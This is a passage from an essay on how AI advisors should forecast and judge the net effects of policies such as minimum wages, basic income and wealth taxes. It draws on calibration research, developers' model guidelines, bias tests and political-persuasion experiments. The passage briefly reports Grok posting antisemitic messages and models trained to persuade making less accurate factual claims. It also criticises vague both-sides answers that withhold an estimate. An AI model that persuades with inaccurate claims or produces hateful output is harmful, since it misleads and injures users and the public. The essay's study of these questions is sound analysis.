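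| Subsidies create jobs | +1 | +1 | *x* + 1 | +1 point |
| Subsidies destroy jobs | −1 | −1 | *x* + 1 | −1 point |

A model that always forecasts *x* + 1 is perfectly calibrated in both worlds. Its errors also follow the same pattern in both, so checking its forecasts against job growth could never show which world it was in. But a mayor deciding whether to raise the subsidy needs opposite advice in the two worlds.

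The forecast can even lead the mayor to a worse decision. Suppose subsidies create jobs, *x* is 1, and the mayor expects a higher subsidy to help. The model correctly forecasts growth of 2. But the mayor wrongly believes that towns have been cutting the subsidy by 1 unit, in which case the forecast should equal 1 − *e*. Since the forecast is 2, the mayor concludes that *e* is −1 and leaves the subsidy alone. Without the forecast, the mayor would have raised the subsidy, and the town could have expected growth of 2 instead of 1.

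The mayor misunderstood the forecast's assumptions about policy. If the model's makers had said that towns had been raising the subsidy, the mayor would have set 1 + *e* equal to 2 and reached the right answer. An advisor that forecasts unemployment should also say which policies it expects to be in force. "Unemployment will probably be about 5% in 2029 if current benefits and taxes stay in place" is much more useful to someone deciding on a reform than the same forecast without the condition.

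### What happens if the law passes?

It is usually clear which policy the user of a chatbot has in mind, so a natural solution is to ask for two conditional forecasts, one of how likely unemployment is to rise if the law passes and one of how likely it is to rise if the law fails. The difference between these forecasts may not be the effect of the law, even though it looks like it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a recession. A government has an 80% chance of passing a basic income in a recession and a 20% chance otherwise. Unemployment has a 90% chance of rising in a recession and a 10% chance otherwise, and the basic income has no effect on it at all. If the law passes, there is an 80% chance that the country is in a recession, so the correct forecasts are:

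- Unemployment rises if the law passes: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%
- Unemployment rises if the law fails: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

A perfect forecaster would give these answers. They differ only because governments are more likely to pass the law in bad times, but a reader would probably conclude that the law increases the chance of a rise in unemployment by 48 percentage points.

An advisor can avoid this mistake by holding the circumstances fixed. In a recession, the chance of rising unemployment is 90% with or without the law, so the law has no effect. This works only if the advisor knows which circumstances influence both the law and the outcome. The advisor can also imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law takes effect. The toss doesn't depend on the economy, so any remaining difference between the forecasts with and without the law must come from the law.

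Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because if the law fails, nobody can score the forecast of what would have happened had it passed. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's forecasts fit together, which can be done without knowing the outcomes. For example, the probability that a law passes and unemployment rises should equal the probability that it passes multiplied by the probability that unemployment rises if it does. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores. Such a test can catch careless forecasts, but it can't show that a model understands causes, since the forecasts of 74% and 26% are also consistent.

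### Do the words match the confidence?

Users mostly see a model's confidence expressed in words rather than probabilities. A model may state a claim flatly when its internal confidence is low, or hedge a claim that it would repeat every time it was asked. *Faithful calibration* is the match between a model's internal confidence and the confidence its words convey, whereas ordinary calibration compares confidence with how often the model is right.

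Researchers often estimate internal confidence by asking the same question many times. If *c* out of *K* new answers contradict a claim *s*, the confidence is:

conf(*s*) = 1 − *c*/*K*

They then estimate the claim's *decisiveness*, dec(*s*), which is how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging by its wording. An answer with *n* claims gets a faithfulness score of 1 minus the average gap between the two:

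*F* = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |dec(*s*) − conf(*s*)|

Suppose a model writes "A social media ban will reduce anxiety among teenagers", which has a decisiveness of 1. The user asks the same question 20 more times, and 8 of the answers contradict the claim. The model's confidence is then 0.6, and the faithfulness of its answer is also 0.6. If it had written "will probably reduce", and readers took this to mean about 65%, the faithfulness would have been 0.95.

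Gal Yona and colleagues introduced this measure in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). Their summary score, cMFG, averages faithfulness separately at each level of confidence and weights every level equally. Otherwise, a model that was sure of most things could score well by always sounding certain, but under cMFG it gets only 0.5. They found that models tended to answer decisively even when their internal confidence was low. A follow-up, *MetaFaith* (2025), found that ordinary requests to express uncertainty helped only slightly, while prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

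These scores depend on how people interpret words such as "perhaps", but a model might use the words differently and still be consistent. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, it calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained the phrase. If a consistent model's average for "probably" is 0.7 on history questions, for example, it should also be 0.7 on medical ones.

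The same phrase often reflected different levels of confidence in different subjects. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average confidence on one set of questions to predict GPT-5's confidence on new questions from that set, the typical error was 0.11. For questions from a different set, it was 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but its confidence hardly differed from phrase to phrase, so a reader would learn little from which one it chose. For most models, phrases ranked in a similar order of confidence across subjects, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user should therefore pay more attention to whether a model hedges than to whether it writes "likely" or "probably".

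Other researchers have compared the words directly with the truth. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used people's ratings of hedged sentences to train a program that converts wording into a confidence score. They then grouped answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives the gap for GPT-5 mini, in percentage points, on three sets of factual questions:

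| How the model expressed confidence | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its usual wording | 48 | 25 | 29 |
| Words, after a request to hedge when unsure | 34 | 21 | 23 |
| A number | 29 | 32 | 33 |

Asking the model to hedge helped on all three question sets, but a large gap remained. Numbers did worse than hedged words on two of the sets and better on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 20% of answers right. So an advisor can't solve the problem just by adding a percentage.

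A separate program can also correct an answer's wording after the model writes it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts that estimate using the model's past accuracy, and rewrites the answer with phrases that match. This improved calibration by up to 58%. Fitting the adjustment requires questions with known answers, so a developer could not fit it directly to net-effect questions.

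Wording that faithfully reflects a model's confidence can still be wrong. In the *MillStone* tests, Llama 3.1 8B was completely confident about keeping the US penny, by the repeated-answer measure, so the most faithful wording would have been the firmest, even though most other models disagreed. An advisor should therefore hedge when its answers are inconsistent, but it shouldn't treat consistency as a reason to sound sure, because it may give the same answer every time either because the evidence is strong or only because it learned one side of the argument.

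## Should the model state an overall verdict, and what do developers tell it to do?

Once a model has estimated a policy's effects and how reliable the estimate is, it can tell the user whether the benefits outweigh the harms, or it can only describe the considerations. Chatbots mostly decline to recommend a vote, but users rarely ask for one. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The rules for other political questions therefore matter much more, and they are less clear.

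### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic publishes the principles it uses to train its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith. Anthropic says Claude should be as confident as the evidence justifies, even if that means disagreeing with a government or an official scientific body. Claude should also avoid "epistemic cowardice", which Anthropic treats as a breach of honesty and defines as giving "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people".

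That definition depends on the model's motive, which the parent who asked about a social media ban can't infer from the two-sentence agnostic reply. The reply would be cowardly if the model had a view and hid it, but not if it had no better answer.

Other passages call for restraint. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Askell and Carlsmith worry that people could depend too much on AI and that people's views could become more alike. They still expect Claude to share its views and to say when a claim is false. On political topics, it should be even-handed, avoid unsolicited opinions as most professionals do with the public, and try to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

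Most net-effect questions lack both kinds of consensus, so this last rule applies to nearly all of them. But listing perspectives is a poor answer to a factual disagreement. If economists disagree about how many jobs a minimum wage destroys, Claude can combine their studies into a range and say which end is more likely. The word "unsolicited" also matters, because a parent who asks whether a ban would do more good than harm has asked for an opinion.

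### OpenAI's rules

In the 27 October 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support when answering factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it told them to generally give context without taking a stance. A net-effect question is partly factual and partly moral, and none of the Spec's categories covered that combination.

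The same version did prohibit some uninformative claims of uncertainty. In one example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. Replying that the reasons are "all just speculation" is a violation, because the model could have reported the likely reasons.

It also ranked the possible results of answering a question. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order doesn't tell a model when to answer, because that depends on how much worse each result is than the one above it. Suppose a hedged answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, a confident answer earns 2 or loses 2, and no answer scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the model's favoured answer is right, its expected scores are:

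- Hedged: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1
- Confident: 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2

A confident answer's expected score is always double a hedged answer's, so a model that is 51% sure should sound certain. But if a confident wrong answer loses 8 points, the confident answer's expected score becomes 10*p* − 8, and the model should hedge unless it is more than 87.5% sure. Both sets of points fit OpenAI's ranking, but the first rewards a model for sounding surer than it is. OpenAI asked for more caution when the stakes are high, which suggests that it had something like the second in mind.

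By default, the model should express uncertainty in ordinary language and avoid percentages. It may still give a range for an uncertain quantity, such as "45,000 to 68,000 jobs", and users can ask for a probability. Both numbers and hedging words matched GPT-5 mini's accuracy poorly, so avoiding percentages loses little in casual conversation. For net-effect questions, though, I would have the model give percentages by default, because "probably" could mean 55% or 90%.

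OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then. Its *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update on how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would help when a user misremembers the result of a basic income trial. The current version, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values, two of which bear directly on verdicts. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

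Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. According to one new passage, a model that privately decides what future society should choose "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". That is a good reason to leave the choice of policy to the user, but not to withhold a forecast of its effects.

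### Other developers' rules

Under Google's published guidelines, its Gemini app should present several points of view on divisive topics in a balanced way, unless the user requests a particular one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue without favouring either. It also reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% to below 2%.

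xAI took a different approach with Grok. In July 2025, its published instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

A July 2025 executive order requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and that acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. None of these rules covers how to combine conflicting effects into a total.

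### A model answer on taxing the wealthy

The October 2025 Spec included an approved answer to the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The answer has 54 words on the benefits (revenue, better public services and fairness), then 64 on the drawbacks (less investment, slower growth, weaker incentives and wealthy people moving their money abroad). It ends with the point that the decision involves "balancing revenue goals, economic impact, and societal values".

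Most people who ask this question already know that higher taxes bring in money and may have side effects. They don't learn from the answer whether any of the side effects are large. The answer attributes the economic risks to "opponents", though whether investment falls is a question of fact. Its wording would also be the same for a rise of 1 or 40 percentage points, and for a tax on income or wealth.

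Researchers have measured several of these channels for income tax. When the top rate goes up, high earners report less income, because they work less or find ways to avoid the tax. Economists measure this with an elasticity, *e*, the percentage by which reported income falls when the share of each extra dollar that people keep falls by 1%. If the top rate is *t*, the share of the expected extra revenue that a small rise loses in this way is:

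*a* × *e* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *a* is the average income of top-rate taxpayers divided by the part of that income above the top-rate threshold. In the United States *a* is about 1.5. A research review by Emmanuel Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz (2012) places the best estimates of *e* between 0.12 and 0.40. With a top rate of 45%, the loss is between 15% and 49%, so the government keeps 51 to 85 cents of each dollar it would have raised if nobody had reacted. Revenue would fall only if *e* were above about 0.81, twice the highest of those estimates.

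The evidence on people moving away is also fairly reassuring, at least for moves within one country. In *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (2016), Cristobal Young and colleagues found that about 2.4% of Americans earning over a million dollars moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9% of the whole population. Some groups, such as top European footballers, are more mobile. The effect on growth is harder to judge. David Hope and Julian Limberg (2022) studied major tax cuts for the rich in 18 wealthy countries over 50 years and found no significant effect on growth or unemployment. There could still be a small effect, and raising taxes may not have the opposite effect of cutting them.

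An answer could use this evidence without taking a side on values:

> A modest rise in the top rate of income tax would very probably raise money, but less than a simple calculation suggests, perhaps 50 to 85 cents for each dollar expected. Few high earners would be likely to move away. I'm much less sure about long-run growth, although past tax cuts for the rich had no clear effect on it. Whether the rise is worthwhile depends on what the money would pay for, and on how you weigh the loss to rich households against the gain to others.

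Someone who believes that high earners are entitled to keep their income could accept every sentence of this and still oppose the tax.

### Would the developers' bias tests catch an empty answer?

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposite sides. For example, one prompt asks for an argument that the Democratic approach to health care is better, and the other asks for an argument that the Republican approach is. Another model grades whether the two responses are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether either is a refusal. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

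OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks the answers for five faults. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

The agnostic reply about the social media ban would do very well on most of these measures:

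| Measure | How the agnostic reply would probably do |
|---|---|
| Equal help for both sides (Anthropic) | Well, because both sides get the same vague reply |
| Acknowledging opposing views (Anthropic) | Well |
| Refusals (both) | Well, because it discusses the topic |
| Dismissing the user's view (OpenAI) | No fault |
| Amplifying the user's slant (OpenAI) | No fault |
| Stating its own political opinion (OpenAI) | No fault |
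| Covering one side more than the other (OpenAI) | No fault |

Anthropic's test somewhat discourages vague lists, because many of its prompts ask for a one-sided essay or argument, and a vague list would fail that task. But neither test rewards a model for weighing the evidence when the prompt simply asks about net effects.

An accurate model could even lose marks on these bias tests. Suppose one user asks why Germany's minimum wage destroyed 900,000 jobs, and another asks why it didn't. The evidence supports the second user, so honest replies to the two would differ, and a grader might mistake the difference for bias. The tests detect bias, as designed, but it would be risky to train a model to score well on them without also measuring how informative it is.

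### The case for a verdict

A user who asks whether a reform would do more good than harm wants help weighing its effects. If the model only lists them, the user has to do the weighing, usually with less knowledge of the research and less time than the model has. In trials by the UK's AI Security Institute, talking to a chatbot about political issues improved people's knowledge about as much as searching the web.

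Withholding a verdict can also mislead. Suppose a model's best estimate is that a reform has an 80% chance of raising employment. If it gives each side an equal paragraph, many readers will infer that the odds are roughly 50-50, even if every sentence is true. The model could prevent this by stating its estimate. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change a user's understanding.

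Withholding a verdict may also favour the status quo. The 2025 Spec warned that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". An agnostic reply does discuss the topic, but someone who hears no reason to support a change will often leave things as they are. But models' verdicts might favour the status quo too, since models in the Waterloo study approved existing plans about twice as often as new ones. Withholding a verdict can also help a reform if a government has already announced it and only strong opposition would stop it.

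### The case against a verdict

Hundreds of newspaper columnists may judge a reform, and many of their errors cancel out, but a popular chatbot gives much the same answer to everyone. If 101 advisers judge a policy independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to 60% if they all repeat what one model told them. Real advisers aren't independent either, but they are probably more so than copies of one model. Consulting a different company's model helps less than it should, because most of the models lean towards intervention.

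Small effects can decide a close vote. Suppose 10% of the 40 million voters in a referendum ask the same chatbot about the proposal, and its verdict moves 3% of them from No to Yes. Those 120,000 people would change the margin by 240,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points.

An overall verdict from a model may also lack legitimacy, because in a democracy voters and their representatives decide which trade-offs to accept, and nobody elected the companies that train the models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company doesn't want to adjudicate morality for society. Some of these companies would also profit from the changes users ask about. A firm that sells AI has an interest in how its model answers a question about mass automation, and users can't inspect the model's training.

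Users also can't always tell who shaped the answer. Anthropic lets businesses that build products on Claude turn off balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for example to provide debate practice. One example in OpenAI's 2025 Spec let a developer instruct the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI noted that the user might not know about the instruction. A verdict from such a product could be advocacy that the developer requested.

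### What the persuasion experiments found

Experiments confirm that AI can change political opinions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points.

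The largest study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, but those claims were also less accurate. Lin and colleagues also found that a chatbot persuaded far fewer people when they barred it from using facts.

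In both experiments the models were trying to persuade, which an honest advisor would not do. An earlier study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) is closer to an ordinary user's situation. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, which is a net-effect question. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, and many of them didn't notice its slant.

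These results are a strong argument against hidden leanings but a weaker one against open verdicts. If facts account for most of the persuasion, a model that selects ten facts and withholds its conclusion keeps most of its influence. Stating the verdict at least lets the user dispute it. However, none of these studies compared the same answer with and without a verdict, and openness may protect people less than hoped. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found that labelling policy messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

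### A verdict on the facts

As a middle position, the model can give a verdict on the facts and leave the value judgments to the user. A reader's comment under *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay about the Spec's 2024 version, proposed separating facts from values instead of presenting "both sides". For example, the model would estimate how likely a reform is to raise employment, by roughly how much, and who would gain or lose. It would then explain which ways of weighing values would make the reform worthwhile.

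This approach keeps most of the benefit of a verdict, because the user gets the model's real estimate. It also meets the objection about legitimacy, because the company isn't deciding how much a lost job matters. Both developers' rules already allow it. Askell and Carlsmith want calibrated claims and warn against unsolicited political opinions. OpenAI wanted evidence on factual questions and neutrality on moral ones, though its approved tax answer didn't combine the two.

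A model can still give millions of people the same wrong answer about employment. The advisor can reduce the damage by naming the studies it relies on and the assumption its verdict depends on most, so that users and journalists can find the mistake. The same mistake can be harder to spot in a list of pros and cons.

Choosing which facts to report also involves values. A model that reports on jobs and incomes but leaves out family life gives the user a partial picture of what might matter, so it should name the outcomes it has counted and invite the user to add others. Sometimes the verdict is the same under very different values. If a tariff would raise prices, reduce employment and fail to protect the industry it was meant to help, people who disagree about values would still call it harmful, and the model should say so plainly.

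Some users will still insist on an overall answer. The 2025 Spec approved tossing an imaginary coin as one reply to a user who demanded that the model pick a side, but a coin toss ignores the evidence. The model would do better to ask how much the user cares about each effect and apply those weights. On wages and jobs alone, Germany's minimum wage breaks even if one lost job counts as much as roughly 60 to 90 pay rises. The model can tell a user who puts the figure at 20 that the law did more good than harm, and tell a user who puts it at 200 the opposite.

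## How can an answer be built channel by channel?

An advisor can reach a verdict on the facts by estimating each channel separately and adding up the results. The arithmetic is simple, and it shows which assumptions matter most. Choosing the numbers is harder, because some of the numbers for a sweeping reform will be little more than educated guesses.

### The procedure

1. Fix the question. State the change, what pays for it, the baseline, the time horizon and the outcome.
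2. List the channels. If a study has measured several of them together, enter them as one, or the total will count them twice.
3. Give each channel a sign, a best estimate, a range and a grade for the evidence behind it. Weaker evidence calls for a wider range.
4. Add up the best estimates and combine the ranges.
5. Widen the result to allow for channels that nobody has thought of.
6. Find the deciding assumptions by checking how far each number would have to move to reverse the sign.
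7. State the verdict, how confident it is and what it depends on. If the change improves one outcome and worsens another, give the value weight at which the verdict would flip.

The grade in step 3 should describe how well the evidence answers the user's question, which isn't the same as how good the study was. An evidence clearinghouse run by the US Administration for Children and Families rates a large trial of cash payments as "High". That rating makes sense for the effect of three years of cash on the poorer adults who received it. An advisor asked about a permanent national scheme should grade the same trial lower and give a wider range.

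### Adding up the channels

Suppose a government plans to cut the standard working week from 40 hours to 32 without reducing weekly pay. A user asks whether this would raise the share of adults in work after five years. The advisor lists four channels, with effects in percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

| Channel | Best estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hire people to cover the lost hours | +3 | 1 |
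| Higher hourly costs lead firms to cut jobs | −2 | 2 |
| Parents and carers who couldn't work 40 hours take jobs | +1 | 1.5 |
| Some firms move abroad | −0.5 | 1 |

The standard deviation shows how unsure the advisor is. For hiring, the advisor estimates about a two-in-three chance that the true effect is between 2 and 4 points.

The best estimates add up to +1.5. The standard deviations don't simply add up, because an overestimate in one channel will often cancel an underestimate in another. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is:

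√(1² + 2² + 1.5² + 1²) = √8.25 ≈ 2.87

The best estimate is therefore 1.5 / 2.87 = 0.52 standard deviations above zero. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that the reform raises employment is about 70%.

The list is probably incomplete. Shorter hours might also change how many people retire early, for instance, or how fast firms automate. The advisor can add a line for missing channels with a best estimate of 0, since it doesn't know whether they would help or harm, and a standard deviation of 4. The total is still +1.5, but its standard deviation rises to √(8.25 + 16) ≈ 4.92, and the chance of a positive effect falls to about 62%.

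The same figures imply a 15% chance that the reform makes little difference, changing employment by 1 point or less in either direction. Models tend to underrate the chance of such a small effect. There is a 54% chance that employment rises by more than 1 point and a 31% chance that it falls by more than 1 point.

Independence is a strong assumption, because all four estimates might rely on the same mistaken forecast of economic growth. If the errors in each pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the original 70% would fall to 63% even before the allowance for missing channels.

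### Finding the deciding assumptions

A smaller channel can matter more to the verdict than the largest one. The next table leaves out the allowance for missing channels and shows how much each listed channel contributes to the variance (the square of the standard deviation). It also shows how low each effect would have to be to make the total zero, if the other estimates were right.

| Channel | Share of variance | Total is zero if the effect is | Chance of an effect that low |
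|---|---|---|---|
| New hiring | 12% | +1.5 | 7% |
| Higher costs | 48% | −3.5 | 23% |
| Carers | 27% | −0.5 | 16% |
| Moves abroad | 12% | −2 | 7% |

New hiring has the largest effect, but higher costs account for almost half the variance and are the most likely to reverse the conclusion. An advisor with time to find one more study should therefore choose one on costs. If it showed that the cost effect was exactly −2, the chance of a positive total would rise from 70% to 77%.

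The same study would raise the chance only from 62% to 63% if the advisor includes the allowance for missing channels. The allowance then makes up about two-thirds of the variance, so more research on the listed channels can't help much. The advisor would do better to look for a country that has already shortened its working week and measure the total effect there.

Models seem to be bad at identifying which assumptions their answers depend on, although asking them would be easier. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models forecast 15 events from Metaculus and 59 college basketball games, many times each. They defined a crux as a question on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They also asked models to name the cruxes in advance. The predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than if someone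 had shuffled the two lists together.

One event was the possible bankruptcy of Frontier Airlines. The model's advance list of cruxes included whether the airline would keep enough cash. This is obviously important, but it can't explain why forecasts differ if they all rest on the same assessment of it. One actual crux was how to interpret a bankruptcy-risk score calculated from the company's accounts.

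Reber and colleagues found that reading a single forecast helped but still missed many cruxes. Comparing many forecasts worked much better. For the basketball games, comparing five forecasts revealed 61% of the cruxes that comparing nine did. An advisor can fill in the channel table several times from scratch and look for the rows that change. The forecasts in the study came mostly from small models, so larger models may be better at identifying their own cruxes. Comparing forecasts can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, so the advisor should still check how far each number would have to move to change the answer.

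### Do made-up numbers give false precision?

The "62%" looks like a measurement, even though half the numbers behind it are guesses. But without the table, the advisor would still be guessing the size of each channel, and the user couldn't see those guesses. Someone who runs a small firm might know that the cost estimate is far too low, but they can say so only if the advisor has written it down.

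To avoid claiming too much, the advisor can vary the numbers it guessed and report only what stays true. Halving the standard deviation for missing channels gives a 67% chance of a positive effect, and doubling it gives 57%. The advisor can say "somewhat more likely to raise employment than to lower it" because that holds across the range, but it shouldn't say "62%".

The best estimate of 0 for missing channels is also a guess. If the missing channels lower the total by more than 1.5 points on average, the verdict reverses. Zero is reasonable when the advisor has no idea what it has left out, but if similar reforms have usually turned out worse than expected, the advisor should use a negative number.

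The ranges will probably be too narrow as well. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested models on questions that call for a rough estimate, such as those in school science competitions, and found their ranges overconfident. People make the same mistake. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, almost half of the actual working times fell in the extreme 1% tails of people's estimates. Neither splitting the tasks into parts nor training made a difference, but a procedure that encouraged people to set generous upper and lower limits did help. An advisor can do the same by working out the highest and lowest believable effects before it settles on a best estimate.

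### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

The evidence that splitting an estimate into parts improves it is mixed. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), 280 people estimated ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Splitting helped a great deal when the quantity was large and unfamiliar. Direct estimates of the number of US car accidents in a year were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while those built from parts were typically wrong by a factor of less than 2. Across the six large quantities, the median improvement was about 20-fold.

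Splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. People who directly estimated how many Argentines moved to the US each year were wrong by a factor of 5, while those who split the question were wrong by a factor of 47. MacGregor and Armstrong argue that splitting works only when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and the parts' errors don't point in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

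These results are about multiplying parts, whereas net-effect questions mostly require adding them. They still suggest that an advisor should split up a large quantity, such as the annual cost of a basic income, which runs to trillions of dollars. There is less reason to expect a better estimate from splitting up an effect of a few percentage points, especially if someone has already measured the total.

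When AI forecasters split a question into parts, the benefit seems to come from the extra research rather than the splitting itself. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024. Models told to break an event into parts had slightly worse Brier scores, though the difference could have been due to chance. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write three to five sub-questions for each of 500 forecasting questions, then research and forecast each sub-question. Adding these results improved the final forecasts' Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132.

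Answering the sub-questions also involved additional research, some of it done two days later, so splitting the question may explain only part of the improvement. The improvement came entirely from a drop in calibration error, from 0.026 to 0.008. The measure of informativeness got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. Working through the parts apparently made the model's confidence more appropriate without making it better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

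An advisor should therefore estimate the net effect directly before filling in the table. If that estimate is very different from the table's result, the advisor has probably left out a channel or counted one twice. There is little evidence that the table makes verdicts on policies more accurate, so the main reason to use it is that users can check it.

### What the basic income trials found

A universal basic income is a good test of the procedure because researchers have studied some of its channels very well and others hardly at all. Suppose a user asks whether it would do more good than harm in the United States. The advisor has to pick a version, in this case a permanent $1,000 a month for every adult, added to existing benefits and funded by higher income taxes. The advisor then compares it with the present system over ten years.

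The best US evidence on recipients comes from a trial organised by the non-profit OpenResearch. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that 1,000 low-income adults in two states received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The payments reduced the share of recipients in the labour market by 3.9 percentage points, and recipients worked one to two hours a week less. Their partners' hours fell by about as much. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents.

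Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure. They didn't find better jobs, although they could afford to search for longer. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

An advisor should give large US trials of guaranteed income much more weight than small ones. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, found 30 randomised trials with results on employment. On average, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, but the results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, so the average has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Half of the trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and on average 37% of participants dropped out of the data. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, employment fell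 by an average of 3.2 points. The OpenResearch trial is one of these four, so an advisor shouldn't count them as separate confirmation of its results.

In poorer countries, cash seems to increase work. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, summarises a review of 115 studies of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. The payments raised income, school enrolment and the amount people worked. Very poor people may work more because they can use the money to start a business. An AI advisor should therefore give users in Kenya and Ohio different answers about whether cash increases or reduces work.

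Since 1982, Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, a payment that is both universal and permanent. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a baseline built from other states. The dividend had no effect on employment, though it raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Employment did better in businesses that sell mainly to local people, which suggests that residents spent the money nearby and created jobs. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, less than a seventh of $12,000 a year, and nobody's taxes rose to pay for it.

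### Why the models find much larger effects

No trial has included the taxes that would fund a basic income, so economists estimate their effects with general-equilibrium models, which simulate how wages, interest rates and tax rates across a whole economy respond to the policy. *Universal Basic Income* (Daruich and Fernández, 2022) simulated a payment of $1,000 a month in 2020 dollars, funded by a tax on earnings. In the simulation, GDP was 19.9% lower in the long run, and hours worked fell by 17% among college graduates and 23% among other workers. In the OpenResearch trial, earnings and hours fell by only 5% to 6%.

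The model and the trials give fairly similar results for how people react to receiving money. When Daruich and Fernández gave people in their model lottery prizes, each $100 reduced yearly earnings by about $2, which is between the figures other researchers found for real winners in Sweden ($1.31) and the US ($2.34). The larger effects come from what a trial leaves out. The tax on an extra dollar of earnings rises by 29 percentage points at first and by about 35 in the long run. People also save less, which leaves firms with less to invest, and parents spend less on their children's skills.

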